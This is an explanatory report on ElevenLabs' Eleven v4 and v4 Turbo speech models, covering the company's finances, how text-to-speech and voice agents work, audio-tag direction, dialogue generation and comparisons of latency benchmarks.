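# ElevenLabs' Eleven v4 speech models and the products of its November 2026 New York Summit

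## The company, its earlier models and how synthetic speech works

Eleven v4 and Eleven v4 Turbo are text-to-speech (TTS) models, which turn written text into spoken audio. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company headquartered in London, released both on 28 September 2026. In *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, the company's founders, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), described v4 as their most expressive model so far and Turbo as its faster variant for live conversation. Customers could use the models through ElevenLabs' own products and through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Webrazzi covered the release a day later in *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026). ElevenLabs last edited its launch post on 19 October, so the current wording may differ from the original.

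In mid-2026, chief executive Mati Staniszewski played samples of v4 at the company's ElevenSummit in Warsaw, according to XYZ's *ElevenLabs wants AI to sound human*. The synthetic voices talked about the city, changed accents, whispered and sang. Staniszewski told the audience that the model was still unreleased. The company had chosen the samples, and nobody outside it could yet try the model on other text.

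The New York Summit on 11 November came six weeks after the release of v4 and concerned other products. *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026) lists them: fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a business's own data), an Interaction Engine that manages a conversation's timing and chooses models for it, Memory and Routines for voice agents, an app called ElevenAI, a Partner Program and a Marketplace. Murphy presents much of this as still to come, calling the Interaction Engine a preview, placing fine-tuning in "the coming months" and describing Memory and Routines in the future tense.

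### The company

Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski, who met as teenagers in Warsaw, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. According to XYZ, they thought most of the industry was working on machine intelligence, while communication between machines and people would be the harder bottleneck. The company first sold synthetic voices for uses such as audiobooks and video. It now also sells speech-to-text models and ElevenAgents, a platform where businesses build and run voice and chat agents.

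ElevenLabs' revenue has grown quickly. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, Staniszewski said that the company took about 20 months from its first human-sounding model, in early 2023, to reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue, then about ten months to reach $200 million and five more to reach $300 million at the end of 2025. *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026) adds that the host put the current rate near $600 million and that Staniszewski did not dispute it. The company reported passing $600 million in annualised revenue that month, according to *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer* (Dina, 2026). Sacra, an outside source, estimates that it reached that level in June. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's income over a full year, so none of these figures means that ElevenLabs has yet taken in $600 million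 in twelve months.

Enterprise customers account for a growing share of ElevenLabs' revenue. In a post of 2 September, the company put their share at 55% (ElevenLabs, 2026); Dina gives 40% for the year before. The company also reported more than 15 million agent conversations a week in that post, and later described this as three times the February level. Both the 55% and the conversation count are the company's own figures, and the count does not measure how many callers got what they called for.

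The $22 billion valuation often given for ElevenLabs comes from a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from existing holders. On 3 July, Stan (2026), in *ElevenLabs in talks for tender offer at $22bn valuation, doubling February mark*, described the talks as early, and press reports still referred to talks at the start of September. ElevenLabs (2026) announced on 30 September that it had closed the $300 million offer at that valuation. Dina (2026), in *‘Let our people share in some of the value’*, reported that the sellers were employees and existing investors, so the money went to them and not to the company. They sold about 1.4% of ElevenLabs, and the $22 billion valuation applies the price of those shares to the whole company.

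The earlier valuation of $11 billion was based instead on new investment in the company. Bloomberg's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026) reported in February that ElevenLabs was raising $500 million for technology and expansion from investors led by Sequoia Capital. Staniszewski has since said that he wants the company to be ready for a stock market listing within two to two and a half years.

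### How a text-to-speech model works

Text specifies the words but gives only hints about pitch, pace, loudness and pauses, and none about whose voice is speaking. A TTS model has to supply this missing information, and modern systems usually do so in stages.

The first stage turns the text into units that a neural network can process. These may be letters, fragments of words, or phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. The system must also interpret symbols before or during this step. Reeve, in *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available*, gives the example of the telephone number "+49 170 9876543", which some ElevenLabs models read out as "nine million eight hundred seventy-six thousand" and so on, whereas a person would read each digit separately. Text normalisation is the conversion of such symbols into speakable words. It takes time, so ElevenLabs leaves it off by default in Flash v2.5,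 one of its fast older models.

In the second stage, the network predicts a compact representation of the sound. Raw audio is awkward to predict directly because each second of a recording may contain 24,000 measurements. Many recent systems therefore use a codec, a pair of networks in which one compresses audio into a short series of codes and the other reconstructs the audio from them. If a codec divides each second into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight codes, the speech model has to predict 600 codes per second, a fortieth of the original number of values. Older neural systems often predicted a spectrogram instead, which charts how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time.

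One common way to predict the codes resembles the way a language model writes text. If x is the text, v a numerical description of the voice, and a₁, a₂, …, a_T the successive slices of coded sound, the network learns the probability

P(a₁, …, a_T | x, v) = P(a₁ | x, v) × P(a₂ | a₁, x, v) × … × P(a_T | a₁, …, a_{T−1}, x, v).

Each slice thus depends on the text, on the voice and on all the sound that came before it. Engineers train the network on many hours of recorded speech with transcripts, adjusting it until it assigns high probability to what the speakers really did. To generate speech, the system draws one slice at a time from these probabilities. Two runs on the same sentence can therefore differ in emphasis or mood, which is welcome in a voice actor's tool and much less so in a telephone service that must behave the same way on every call. (Other designs generate many slices together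 and refine them over several passes.)

Finally, a decoder converts the codes into a waveform, the signal that drives a loudspeaker. Speech can start sooner if the system decodes early slices while the network is still predicting later ones. The delay before the first sound then depends largely on the size of the network and the amount of computation the codec requires, so there is a trade-off between quality and speed. Inworld's *ElevenLabs v3 Is Now GA. Here's What Developers Should Know* (2026), a page by a competitor, quotes ElevenLabs' documentation as attributing the slowness of Eleven v3 to a larger model and a higher-fidelity codec.

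It is unclear how closely v4 follows this general scheme. Staniszewski and Dabkowski call its architecture "entirely new", but the passage under that heading describes only how the speech sounds and how fast it arrives. ElevenLabs' *Models*, the company's technical list of its products, gives languages, text limits and delays but doesn't describe the network's design either.

### The chain inside a voice agent

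A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and can act in other software, for instance by booking an appointment. In the most common design, described in Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)*, a speech-to-text model transcribes the caller's speech, a large language model (LLM) composes a reply, and finally a TTS model speaks it. The industry calls this a cascade.

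Limebear's *Interaction models* follows a single question through ElevenLabs' voice pipeline as it stood before v4. A caller asks whether an order has shipped or is still processing. The audio streams to Scribe, the company's speech-to-text model, which transcribes it about 150 milliseconds behind the voice. Meanwhile, another component estimates whether the caller has finished or only paused. The LLM then receives the question, the conversation so far, the business's standing instructions and the order record, retrieved from the business's database. It generates a reply as text. The TTS model starts turning this into audio, and the caller hears the opening words while the rest is still being produced. Limebear puts the full cycle at under a second in some configurations. The stages overlap, so adding up their individual delays does not give this figure.

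A working agent also needs a component that judges pauses. ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents* lists this turn-taking model as a fourth core part, beside the three that handle speech and language. If it responds too early, the agent talks over the caller, and if it responds too late, the caller hears a silence however fast the TTS model is.

With a cascade, businesses can replace one part, such as the LLM, and keep the others. They can also read the text that passes between the parts when something goes wrong. However, a plain transcript loses most of the caller's tone. In Limebear's example of a tense airline passenger with a cancelled flight, the agent detects the frustration from the passenger's choice of words. To reduce this loss, ElevenLabs builds the speech components itself and passes additional context between them, though Limebear gives no measurement of how much of the tone survives.

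The main alternative is a fused model, in which one network takes in audio and produces audio. ElevenLabs' *Cascaded vs Fused Models* grants that OpenAI's Realtime model, built this way, can sound impressively lifelike in short exchanges, but argues that such systems are harder to debug and to keep within a company's rules. ElevenLabs has a commercial interest in that argument, since it sells the parts of a cascade. The distinction has also become less clear in its own products. It now offers Eleven Realtime, which it labels speech-to-speech but describes as a set of models that each bundle speech recognition, turn-taking, an LLM and TTS. Its engineers have tuned these parts together, so the customer chooses a single bundle instead of configuring each part of a cascade.

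### Eleven v3

Eleven v3, the predecessor of v4, had a long public trial. ElevenLabs opened an alpha, or early test version, on 5 June 2025, according to Blockchain News' *ElevenLabs Unveils Eleven v3* (2025), which relied on the company's announcement. Developers gained access through the API that August, according to ElevenLabs' *Changelog* (2025). Sources disagree on the date of general release. Blockchain News' *Eleven v3 Latest Release* (2026) traces it to a post on the company's Twitter account on 2 February 2026, while Inworld gives 14 March. The February date is more likely because it comes from ElevenLabs itself.

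Version 3 covered more than 70 languages, compared with 29 for the older Multilingual v2. It also introduced audio tags, which are instructions in square brackets within the text that set how the model speaks a line or add a sound to it. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Eleven v3 (alpha)* gives the example of a line that opens with [whispers] and has [sighs] in the middle. A dialogue mode turned a script with several speakers into one recording in which they could interrupt each other. ElevenLabs had complained that its earlier models sounded good but could not act, and v3 was its first attempt to fix this.

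ElevenLabs acknowledged that the v3 alpha was unreliable. Users had to experiment more with the wording of their scripts than before. Professional voice clones, which imitate a particular person from a recording, could sound worse than in older models. The company advised against using v3 for live conversation, citing its reliability and delay, and recommended the v2.5 Turbo and Flash models instead.

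The model had improved by its general release, according to the company's own tests. Reeve reports that users preferred the new version to the alpha 72% of the time, but the post does not give the number of users, the texts they heard or whether they knew which version was which. The comparison also doesn't show how the model performs against rivals. On an internal benchmark of numbers, symbols and special notation, with 27 categories in eight languages, the error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.9%. It fell from 16.9% to 0.6% for telephone numbers and from 45.6% to 0.6% for chemical formulas, but the model still misread 17.5% of geographic coordinates.

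The main model became more accurate but was still slow. ElevenLabs' *What is Eleven v3?*, a help page from after the alpha, still calls it unsuitable for real-time or conversational use because of its delay and variable consistency. According to ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents, ElevenCreative and ElevenAPI*, the company added a separate model, Eleven v3 Conversational, to its agent platform in February 2026. The advice against live use therefore applies to the standard v3, not the conversational version. ElevenLabs lists the conversational version's median delay as about 165 milliseconds, compared with about 100 for Flash v2.5, excluding the network and the rest of the application. Flash v2.5 is also cheaper but covers only 32 languages. Both versions of v3 are still available and are now labelled "previous generation".

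## Eleven v4: expressive speech and how it is directed

Users direct Eleven v4 much as they did v3, by writing a script, choosing a voice and adding instructions in square brackets. ElevenLabs claims that the new model follows these instructions more reliably and needs fewer of them, because it infers more of the delivery from the words themselves. The company has published plenty of guidance on using these controls, but very little about how the model carries out the instructions.

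### What ElevenLabs has disclosed about the architecture

ElevenLabs describes the architecture as new and also cites a new post-training stack and an unspecified research discovery. Staniszewski and Dabkowski add a new method for capturing speakers' identities, which they say keeps a voice consistent through an audiobook or an agent's conversation. Neither their post nor the developer documentation gives the network's size or identifies the recordings used to train it.

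Post-training is further training of a network that has already learned to speak from a large body of recordings. Typically the model produces several takes of the same line, listeners or a scoring program pick the better ones, and the model is trained to make similar takes more likely. This can improve how well a model follows directions without changing its design, so outsiders can't tell how much of v4's improvement comes from the new architecture and how much from post-training.

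### Published designs for expressive speech

Most speech models that researchers described in 2025 and 2026 predict encoded audio one slice at a time, gradually refine noise into a whole passage of speech, or combine the two methods. ElevenLabs does not say in its launch post or documentation whether v4 uses any of these methods.

Slice-by-slice prediction suits acting because a tremor that begins in one word can carry over into the next, but mistakes carry over too. Long texts are a harder test than short samples, even for a model that rarely fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a one in 100,000 chance of a serious mistake at each slice, and that a second of speech contains 75 slices. The chance of no serious mistakes would be more than 99% for a ten-second line (750 slices), but only about 64% for ten minutes of speech (45,000 slices).

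Diffusion and flow-matching models start from random noise and turn it into speech over several passes. In flow matching, let z be noise and y the coded recording of a spoken line. For any time t between 0 and 1, engineers mix the two:

y_t = (1 − t)z + t·y.

The direction from noise to speech is y − z. Engineers train a network u to predict this direction from the mixture, the time, the text x and the voice v, by making the average of

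‖u(y_t, t, x, v) − (y − z)‖²

as small as possible. To generate a new line, the system draws fresh noise and moves it a small step at a time in the direction that the network predicts. With 20 steps the network runs 20 times over the whole passage, whereas a slice-by-slice model needs 750 successive predictions for a ten-second line. The drawback is that the basic version produces no finished sound until the last step, which is awkward for live use.

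These models also offer a simple way to strengthen a direction such as "frightened". The system computes the network's prediction once with the direction and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

u_guided = u_without + w·(u_with − u_without).

With w = 1, the result is the ordinary prediction, and with w = 2, the direction has twice the weight. If w is too high, the speech sounds overacted or distorted.

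Many systems combine the two designs. A slice-by-slice model first produces a coarse plan of the words and their rhythm, and a flow-matching model then adds the fine detail of the voice.

### From plain text to stacked tags

Eleven v4 takes its first cues from the script. According to a press release from ElevenLabs' Japanese subsidiary, which the entertainment site carried as エンタメラッシュ's *イレブンラボ、「演じる」AI音声モデル「Eleven v4」を提供開始 低遅延版「Eleven v4 Turbo」も同時公開* (2026), the model adapts its delivery to the emotion and situation in the text before any tag comes into play. A short script shows how far this can go:

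> You came back. I thought you had left for good.

The speaker could be relieved, furious or afraid, and these ten words don't show which. A longer passage might, for example if the sentence before had the speaker running to the gate. Punctuation also helps. ElevenLabs' guide to writing scripts, *Best practices*, recommends an ellipsis for a weighty pause and capital letters for emphasis. A writer can also add narration such as "she asked, her voice trembling with sadness", but the model reads the narration aloud too. That is fine in an audiobook, but someone has to cut it out of an advertisement afterwards.

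An audio tag gives the instruction without adding spoken words:

> [whispers] You came back. I thought you had left for good.

The tag settles how loud and breathy the line should be but leaves the emotion open, since people whisper in relief as well as in fear. Tags are free text, so the writer can be more specific and change the direction partway through:

> [whispers, relieved] You came back. [long pause] [voice hardening into anger] I thought you had left for GOOD.

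This version sets the opening mood, the pause, the turn to anger and the stressed word, but it also gives the model more chances to miss an instruction. The Japanese release claims that v4 handles several tags in one line far more steadily than v3 did. ElevenLabs' guide includes tags closer to ordinary stage directions, such as [Low, steady voice, restrained urgency], and Staniszewski and Dabkowski give [said angrily in French accent]. ElevenLabs' *Text to Dialogue* lists tags that set a whole manner of speaking instead of a single emotion, including [auctioneer] and [wrestling match].

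Eleven v4 does not support Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML), a standard set of commands that older systems use to control pauses, speed, pitch and emphasis. Limebear's *What are Audio Tags?* suggests replacements: [pause], an ellipsis or a line break for a timed break, [rushed] for a faster rate, and [excited] for a higher pitch. These are easier to write but less exact. SSML can specify a one-second break, while [pause] leaves the length to the model. An excited voice also differs from a calm one in more than pitch. A producer who needs a pause of a precise length will still have to insert the silence in an audio editor.

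Users who don't want to write tags can press an "Enhance" button, which sends the script to a large language model. ElevenLabs publishes the model's instructions, which allow it to add tags, capitals and punctuation but not to change any words. The model may not use tags such as [grinning] and [standing], because they describe nothing audible, and it may not add music or sound effects.

The chosen voice limits what any tag can do. ElevenLabs says a delivery works best if the recordings behind the voice already contain it. Its guide is somewhat inconsistent about whether a voice can produce deliveries missing from its recordings. One passage suggests that a voice with no whispering in its recordings should still be able to whisper, though perhaps less reliably, while another warns that a "hyped" voice won't whisper convincingly. The company advises customers to test each combination of voice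 and tag.

### Sound effects, pronunciation and repairs

Tags can also add sound effects. A writer can put [light rain] or [phone buzzing] into a line, and the model generates the sound together with the speech. In one of ElevenLabs' examples, [applause] precedes a host's welcome and [gunshot] comes just before the host asks what that was. The position of a tag sets the order of events but not their exact timing, so the company recommends adding effects by hand afterwards when the timing must be precise. Adding them separately also helps in professional work, because the model puts the voice and the rain in the same audio file, where a sound engineer cannot simply turn down the rain.

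Because v4 learned both vocal styles and sound effects, a tag meant as a way of speaking sometimes produces a sound effect, or the reverse. ElevenLabs suggests wording that clearly describes a voice, such as [low, gravelly voice].

For names and technical terms, v4 accepts the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), in which each symbol stands for one speech sound. The writer puts the transcription between forward slashes within the sentence and marks the stressed syllable. Of the version 2 models, only Flash v2 supported this, and it needed a longer SSML command. ElevenLabs says IPA is more consistent in v4 than before, but still varies between voices and phrases. It advises generating a critical word several times and keeping the best result.

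The transcription also has to be right. One of the guide's code samples writes "glucose" as /ɡluːˈkoʊs/, which stresses the second syllable, but English dictionaries stress the first. A model that followed this sample would mispronounce the word.

Producers often like a take except for one sentence. The エンタメラッシュ release says v4 can redo that sentence alone without audible joins, but gives no listening test. The function is older than v4. *Can I regenerate individual words in Studio?*, an ElevenLabs help page from before the release, says users of Studio, the company's editing tool, can select words to replace after generating a whole paragraph. It recommends replacing a complete phrase or sentence. Pitch and pace develop over a phrase, so a single new word has to closely match the words on both sides, while a sentence boundary leaves more room for a change.

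ElevenLabs has not explained how v4 makes the new audio fit. *Can you hear the edit?* describes how Descript does it in its own audio editor. Descript's system takes the recording and the corrected transcript and generates the missing stretch, leaving the sound on either side untouched. It uses the surrounding audio to match the speaker's voice, intonation and pacing, as well as the sound of the room. A fair test of ElevenLabs' promise would be to play listeners edited and unedited recordings and ask which contain an edit. If the joins are inaudible, the listeners should be right about half the time, as they would be by guessing.

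### Dialogue generated as one scene

The simplest way to produce a conversation is to generate each line separately and join the files. For two lines with texts x¹ and x², voices v¹ and v², and sounds a¹ and a², the system then works with

P(a¹ | x¹, v¹) × P(a² | x², v²).

The model generates the second line without access to the first line's text or sound, so if the first speaker sounds hurt, the reply can't soften in response. An editor has to choose the gap between the lines, and can only create an overlap by laying one recording over the other.

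Eleven v4 can instead generate the whole exchange in one go. The user submits a list of turns, each with its own text and voice, and the model produces a single recording a with probability

P(a | x¹, v¹, x², v²).

The model now generates pauses and overlaps, and it can fit each reply to the line before it. According to the Japanese release, this removes the unnatural effect of spliced takes. Writers guide the timing through the script. In an example from ElevenLabs, a customer asks "Hello, is this seat-" and the hyphen cuts the question short. The next turn opens with the tag [jumping in] and finishes the question with "Free?". Limebear also uses [interrupting], and [overlapping] for speakers who talk at the same time.

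The method makes editing harder because both speakers are in one recording, so a producer cannot move one voice without the other. It also works best on short scenes. Although v4 accepts up to 10,000 characters of ordinary text, ElevenLabs recommends at most 2,000 characters in total for a dialogue request, or about two minutes of conversation at the company's rough rate of 1,000 characters a minute. *Create dialogue*, an ElevenLabs technical reference that still has v3 as its default model, warns that longer requests can stop early or return an error.

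For anything longer, ElevenLabs tells developers to split the script and join the resulting audio. A 20-minute podcast would need about ten pieces, and the old problem of separately generated lines returns at each join. Producers can partly hide this by splitting the script where the subject or scene changes.

The older reference gives a limit of ten different voices per request, but the current dialogue page lists no limit. Developers can also place the whole conversation in a setting such as a café, a large hall or a phone call, using a separate parameter instead of tags.

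### Eleven v3 and v4 compared

Most differences between v3 and v4 are matters of degree, and ElevenLabs has given figures for only a few. The table draws on the company's model list, script guide, dialogue pages and launch material.

| Feature | Eleven v3 | Eleven v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | More than 70 | More than 90 |
| Longest ordinary request | 5,000 characters, about 5 minutes | 10,000 characters, about 10 minutes |
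| Recommended dialogue request | Up to 2,000 characters | Up to 2,000 characters |
| Emotion from text alone | Yes | Yes; ElevenLabs claims a deeper reading of context |
| Audio tags | Yes | Yes; ElevenLabs claims greater accuracy, above all with several tags in a line |
| Sound effects within speech | Yes | Yes; the model may confuse them with vocal directions |
| IPA pronunciation | Less consistent, according to ElevenLabs | More consistent, but varies by voice and phrase |
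| SSML break commands | No | No |
| Several speakers in one recording | Yes | Yes; ElevenLabs claims more natural exchanges |
| Professional voice clones | Not fully optimised | Supported |

ElevenLabs strongly recommends switching to v4 and expects better results in almost every case, though it concedes that v3 may suit a few unusual ones. (Limebear dates v3's public release to March 2026, which makes the February date less certain.)

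### How reliably the controls work

Researchers usually test this kind of control by pairing texts with style descriptions and judging whether each recording matches its description. Software can measure pace, pitch and loudness directly, but judging sarcasm or fear requires human listeners or a language model that accepts audio. The model is cheaper, but researchers need to check its judgements against people's.

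Tests of whether a model follows emotion tags depend heavily on the text chosen. "We won!" will probably sound excited even if the model ignores the tag [excited], so a stricter test is to request the same words in a bored or frightened voice. Testers also check that the words are still correct and the speaker still recognisable, because exaggerated expression can garble the words or change the voice.

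ElevenLabs has not released results of this kind for v4. The launch post claims that the model follows tags more accurately than its predecessors but gives no success rate. Its listener tests measured which recording people preferred, and people can prefer a recording that ignores its tags. The company's documentation claims less than its marketing. Limebear promises "full control" over the performance, but the script guide says tags are "not perfect yet" and the dialogue page says they are still under development.

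Criticism from outside the company mostly concerns v3. Artlist, a service for video makers that offers v3 to its customers, calls it an experimental model that trades stability and consistency for expressiveness. Artlist recommends it for short, character-driven pieces whose makers can make several attempts. Runware, which gives developers access to v3, reports that tags don't always work. It found accent tags more dependable than singing, and suggests making two or three takes of either and choosing the best. v4 has to overcome these weaknesses, but we can't tell from reviews of v3 whether it has.

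Generating several takes can make up for an unreliable tag. Suppose a tag works 80% of the time and takes succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least one good take in three is then 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. If a line contains three such tags, the chance that all of them work in a single take is only 0.8³, or about 51%, and three takes raise the chance of a fully correct line to about 88%. A voice agent on a live call can't choose among takes because the caller hears the first one.

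Takes are not fully independent. ElevenLabs reports that regenerating the audio solves roughly half of quality problems in its internal benchmarks, and that the rest usually come from poor training data. If the recording behind a voice is bad, regenerating will not help much. Users of the web dashboard get two free regenerations of each piece if they change neither the text nor the settings.

Users can reduce the variation but not remove it. Setting a seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, makes repeated runs more alike, though small differences may remain. In the older dialogue reference, low values of a setting called stability allow more emotion and more variation between takes, while high values make takes more consistent but can make the voice monotonous.

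Long narration remains a weak point. ElevenLabs markets v4 for audiobooks, and according to the Japanese release, the voice stays more consistent across separately generated passages. But on the front page of its documentation, ElevenLabs recommends Multilingual v2, a model two generations older, to customers who want the most stable long-form output, so audiobook producers still have to choose between a more expressive reading and a steadier one.

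## Eleven v4 Turbo: speech fast enough for live conversation

Eleven v4 Turbo is the version of v4 for live calls, where a late reply can spoil a conversation even if the voice is expressive. It accepts the same expressive controls as the standard model. ElevenLabs recommends v4 for recordings that customers have time to polish and Turbo for anything that has to answer immediately. The company reports that Turbo has a median inference latency of about 100 milliseconds (ms) and a median time to first speech of about 150 ms.

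### Two ways to time a speech model

Inference latency is the time the speech model itself needs before it produces its first audio. It leaves out the network and the LLM that writes the reply. Time to first speech runs from sending the text to hearing the first spoken sound, so it also counts any silence at the start of the audio. ElevenLabs' *Understanding latency*, a help page from before v4, lists the other delays a listener may sit through. With the opening silence added, the total is

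T = n + h + m + s + b,

where n is the network round trip, h the server's handling of the request, m the inference latency, s the opening silence and b the sound that an audio player stores before it starts playing. ElevenLabs puts n at 20 to 200 ms and h at a few milliseconds. Taking m as 100 ms and assuming 25 ms of silence, a user close to the servers would hear speech after about 150 ms, and a distant one after about 330 ms. Many players also store 500 ms of sound to prevent stuttering, which would raise the first total to 650 ms. Turbo's 150 ms therefore describes a short connection and immediate playback.

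Testers have only recently agreed to count opening silence as part of the delay. *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, gives the example of audio that arrives after 100 ms but starts with 250 ms of silence, which counts as 350 ms. Coval, a company that tests voice AI, adopted the same rule on 3 June 2026. That day the median for a speech model from the company Gradium rose from 171.9 to 429.6 ms, although both companies report that the model and its servers had not changed. In August, Gradium released a new model with no opening silence, and its median fell to 214 ms. Figures from before and after June are not comparable, even when they come from the same tester.

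### Outside measurements and the slow tail

Coval publishes its results on a public board. Gradium (2026) copied the board on 8 September, 20 days before ElevenLabs released Turbo. The board then listed 26 models, with 480 measurements for each. The table gives a selection of these results in milliseconds. The last column shows the delay that 95% of requests stayed within.

| Model | Median time to first speech | 95th percentile |
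|---|---|---|
| Fluxions vui | 51 | 96 |
| Inworld TTS Flash 2 | 75 | 111 |
| Palabra TTS v1 | 103 | 144 |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 185 | 225 |
| Gradium TTS | 214 | 346 |
| Deepgram Aura-2 | 290 | 522 |
| Eleven v3 Conversational | 320 | 393 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 440 | 696 |

These results weaken the comparison in ElevenLabs' launch post. Its chart shows Turbo as the fastest model, at 150 ms, with rivals between 262 and 814 ms. On Coval's board, at least seven models from other companies had medians below 262 ms. Either the chart leaves these models out or ElevenLabs tested them under conditions that made them slower. Three of them had medians below 150 ms, so Turbo is probably not the fastest model on the market.

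The board also shows that listeners can wait longer than a company's inference figure suggests. Palabra claimed 35 ms before network delay in a press release published by CIO Dive (2026), while Coval measured 103 ms in September. ElevenLabs used to give about 75 ms for Flash v2.5 and now gives about 100 ms, but Coval's median was 185 ms. If Coval's result for Turbo were also 85 ms above ElevenLabs' current inference figure, listeners would wait about 185 ms rather than 150 ms.

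Coval's test conditions are fairly favorable. It tests only in English and leaves out the time needed to open a connection, which Gradium puts at 50 to 200 ms. In a March test from Paris, Gradium found that Flash v2.5 took 277 ms over an open connection and 324 ms when it had to open a new one. That test used the older method, without opening silence.

Callers notice slow replies more than the typical delay. Half of Aura-2's requests produced speech within 290 ms, but one in 20 took longer than 522 ms. If delays are independent, a call with 20 replies has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of at least one reply that slow. Flash v2.5's delays varied much less, with 40 ms between the median and the 95th percentile. ElevenLabs' two headline figures for Turbo are medians, so they don't show how long its slowest replies take. According to Gradium, Artificial Analysis was timing 21 speech models in November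 but had no latency results for ElevenLabs, so outside data may take a while to arrive.

### The pause between two speakers

Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that Turbo, at about 100 ms, can respond faster than the average pause between two people talking. Stivers and colleagues found in a 2009 *PNAS* paper that this pause averages 208 ms across ten languages. Picovoice, which sells speech software, says pauses usually last 100 to 300 ms and occasionally reach 700 ms. Brooke Hopkins, Coval's founder, uses a figure of around 400 ms in the press release on CIO Dive. Both of Turbo's figures are below the Stivers average and Hopkins's estimate.

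However, the two times being compared cover different steps. The human pause is the whole wait between one person's last sound and the other's first. People can keep it so short because they start preparing an answer while the other person is still talking. Turbo's time is measured only from when the text of the reply reaches the speech model. By then the agent has already decided that the caller has finished, and the LLM has written at least the opening words.

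### The length of a whole turn

Most of a voice agent's delay comes from stages other than speech generation, according to rough estimates from LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents. It estimates 100 to 200 ms for transcription, 300 to 500 ms for the LLM, 100 to 200 ms for speech and 50 to 150 ms for the network. Its practical target for the complete turn is 700 to 1,200 ms, which is 150 ms more than the sum of the four stages at both ends of the range. The table below assigns that 150 ms to detecting the end of the caller's turn.

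| Stage | Fast turn (ms) | Slow turn (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that the caller has finished | 150 | 150 |
| Finishing the transcript | 100 | 200 |
| First words from the LLM | 300 | 500 |
| First sound from the speech model | 100 | 200 |
| Network | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 700 | 1,200 |

The first row is the least certain. An agent that simply waits for half a second of silence would add another 350 ms to both totals. But stages can overlap, because most of the transcript is ready before the caller stops talking.

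If R is the delay from everything except the speech model, switching from a speech model that takes p ms to one that takes q ms shortens the turn by the fraction

(p − q) / (R + p).

The midpoints of the table give R = 800 ms. Replacing the fastest rival in ElevenLabs' chart with Turbo would cut the turn from 1,062 to 950 ms (11%), and replacing the slowest would cut it from 1,614 to 950 ms (41%). Turbo's 150 ms may already include some network time, in which case these totals are slightly too high. A customer who already has a reasonably fast speech model therefore gains little. Even a speech model with no delay would leave the caller waiting 800 ms, nearly four times the average human pause.

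Twilio, which connects businesses' software to the telephone network, allows more time than this. In November 2025, its target for a newly launched agent was a median of 1,115 ms between the caller finishing speaking and hearing the reply, with an upper limit of 1,400 ms. About 230 ms of the target is the time sound takes to travel between the caller's device and the platform, which no speech model can shorten.

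Hopkins makes the better argument that fast speech models leave more time for the other components. A business that is content with a turn of 1,062 ms could switch to Turbo and use the 112 ms it saves for a slower but more capable LLM. It could also have the agent wait a little longer before concluding that the caller has finished, so that the agent interrupts less often.

### Speaking before the sentence is complete

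Streaming shortens the wait without making any of the models faster. In its simpler form, the speech model receives the complete text and sends audio as it generates it, instead of delivering a finished file. Voice agents need a second form, in which the text also arrives in pieces because the LLM is still generating it. ElevenLabs' *Latency optimization* recommends a WebSocket for this, a connection that stays open and carries data in both directions.

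Suppose an LLM writes 400 characters per second and the reply is 600 characters long. A speech model that waits for the whole reply can't start for 1.5 seconds. If it starts after the first 50 characters, it waits only 125 ms, and the LLM writes the rest while the caller is listening. NVIDIA's *Which text-to-speech models generate speech fast enough to keep pace* (2026) calls this early start the key technique for reducing the delay that callers perceive. NVIDIA's own model produces its first data in 78 ms, but with a data-centre chip serving a single stream. ElevenLabs warns that its own delays grow when its servers are busy.

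The amount of text to wait for is a compromise. Developers can set how many characters ElevenLabs' system waits for, or let an automatic mode manage this. In the company's example, the setting is 125 characters, and the model stalls if only 50 have arrived. At 400 characters per second, waiting for 125 characters instead of 50 adds about 190 ms, more than Turbo's entire time to first speech. This is also why LiveKit's *Benchmarks* treat the LLM's first complete sentence as more important for voice than its first fragment of text. An LLM can produce a word or two quickly and then take much longer to finish the sentence.

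Picovoice's *Text-to-Speech Benchmark* measures latency from the LLM's first fragment of text, so its figures include time spent waiting for more text. It reports 335 ms for ElevenLabs' streaming service and 128 ms for Picovoice's own Orca, which runs on the user's device and so avoids network delay. Picovoice was testing its own product against competitors, and the results do not show how Turbo would perform.

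Starting early makes it harder to choose the right emotion. Consider an agent that has received this much of a sentence:

> I've checked your claim, and the insurer has decided to

The next words might be "pay it in full" or "turn it down". A person reading the sentence aloud would sound pleased or sympathetic from the start, but a speech model that begins here has to choose a tone without the word that determines it. For a model that predicts sound slice by slice, the difference is between

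P(a₁ | x₁, …, x_N, v) and P(a₁ | x₁, …, x_k, v),

where a₁ is the first slice of sound, v is the voice, N is the number of characters in the reply and k is the number that have arrived. When k is small, the safest prediction is a neutral tone that suits either ending. The agent then sounds flat, or it changes mood in the middle of the sentence.

The difficulty mostly affects the start of a reply. At ElevenLabs' rough rate of 1,000 characters a minute, 125 characters take about 7.5 seconds to speak. In that time the LLM in this example could write 3,000 more characters, so the speech model would have complete sentences to work from for the rest of the reply.

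Speech companies have worked on this compromise for years. PlayHT promised that its earlier fast model, PlayHT 2.0 Turbo, would group incoming words in a way that balanced expressive speech against a quick start. Audio tags, which Eleven v4 Turbo accepts, are another partial solution. The LLM can open its reply with [sympathetic], which tells the speech model how to begin before the sad news arrives. The LLM has to pick the right tag before it has written the sentence, but it usually has the information to do so, since the insurer's decision is already in the records it has retrieved.

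### What Turbo gives up, and how it differs from Flash

Turbo sacrifices a small amount of audio quality for speed, according to the Japanese press release in エンタメラッシュ. The release gives no measurement of the loss. A blind comparison of v4 and Turbo reading the same lines would show whether listeners notice it, both in the original audio and over a telephone, which removes much of the fine detail in a voice.

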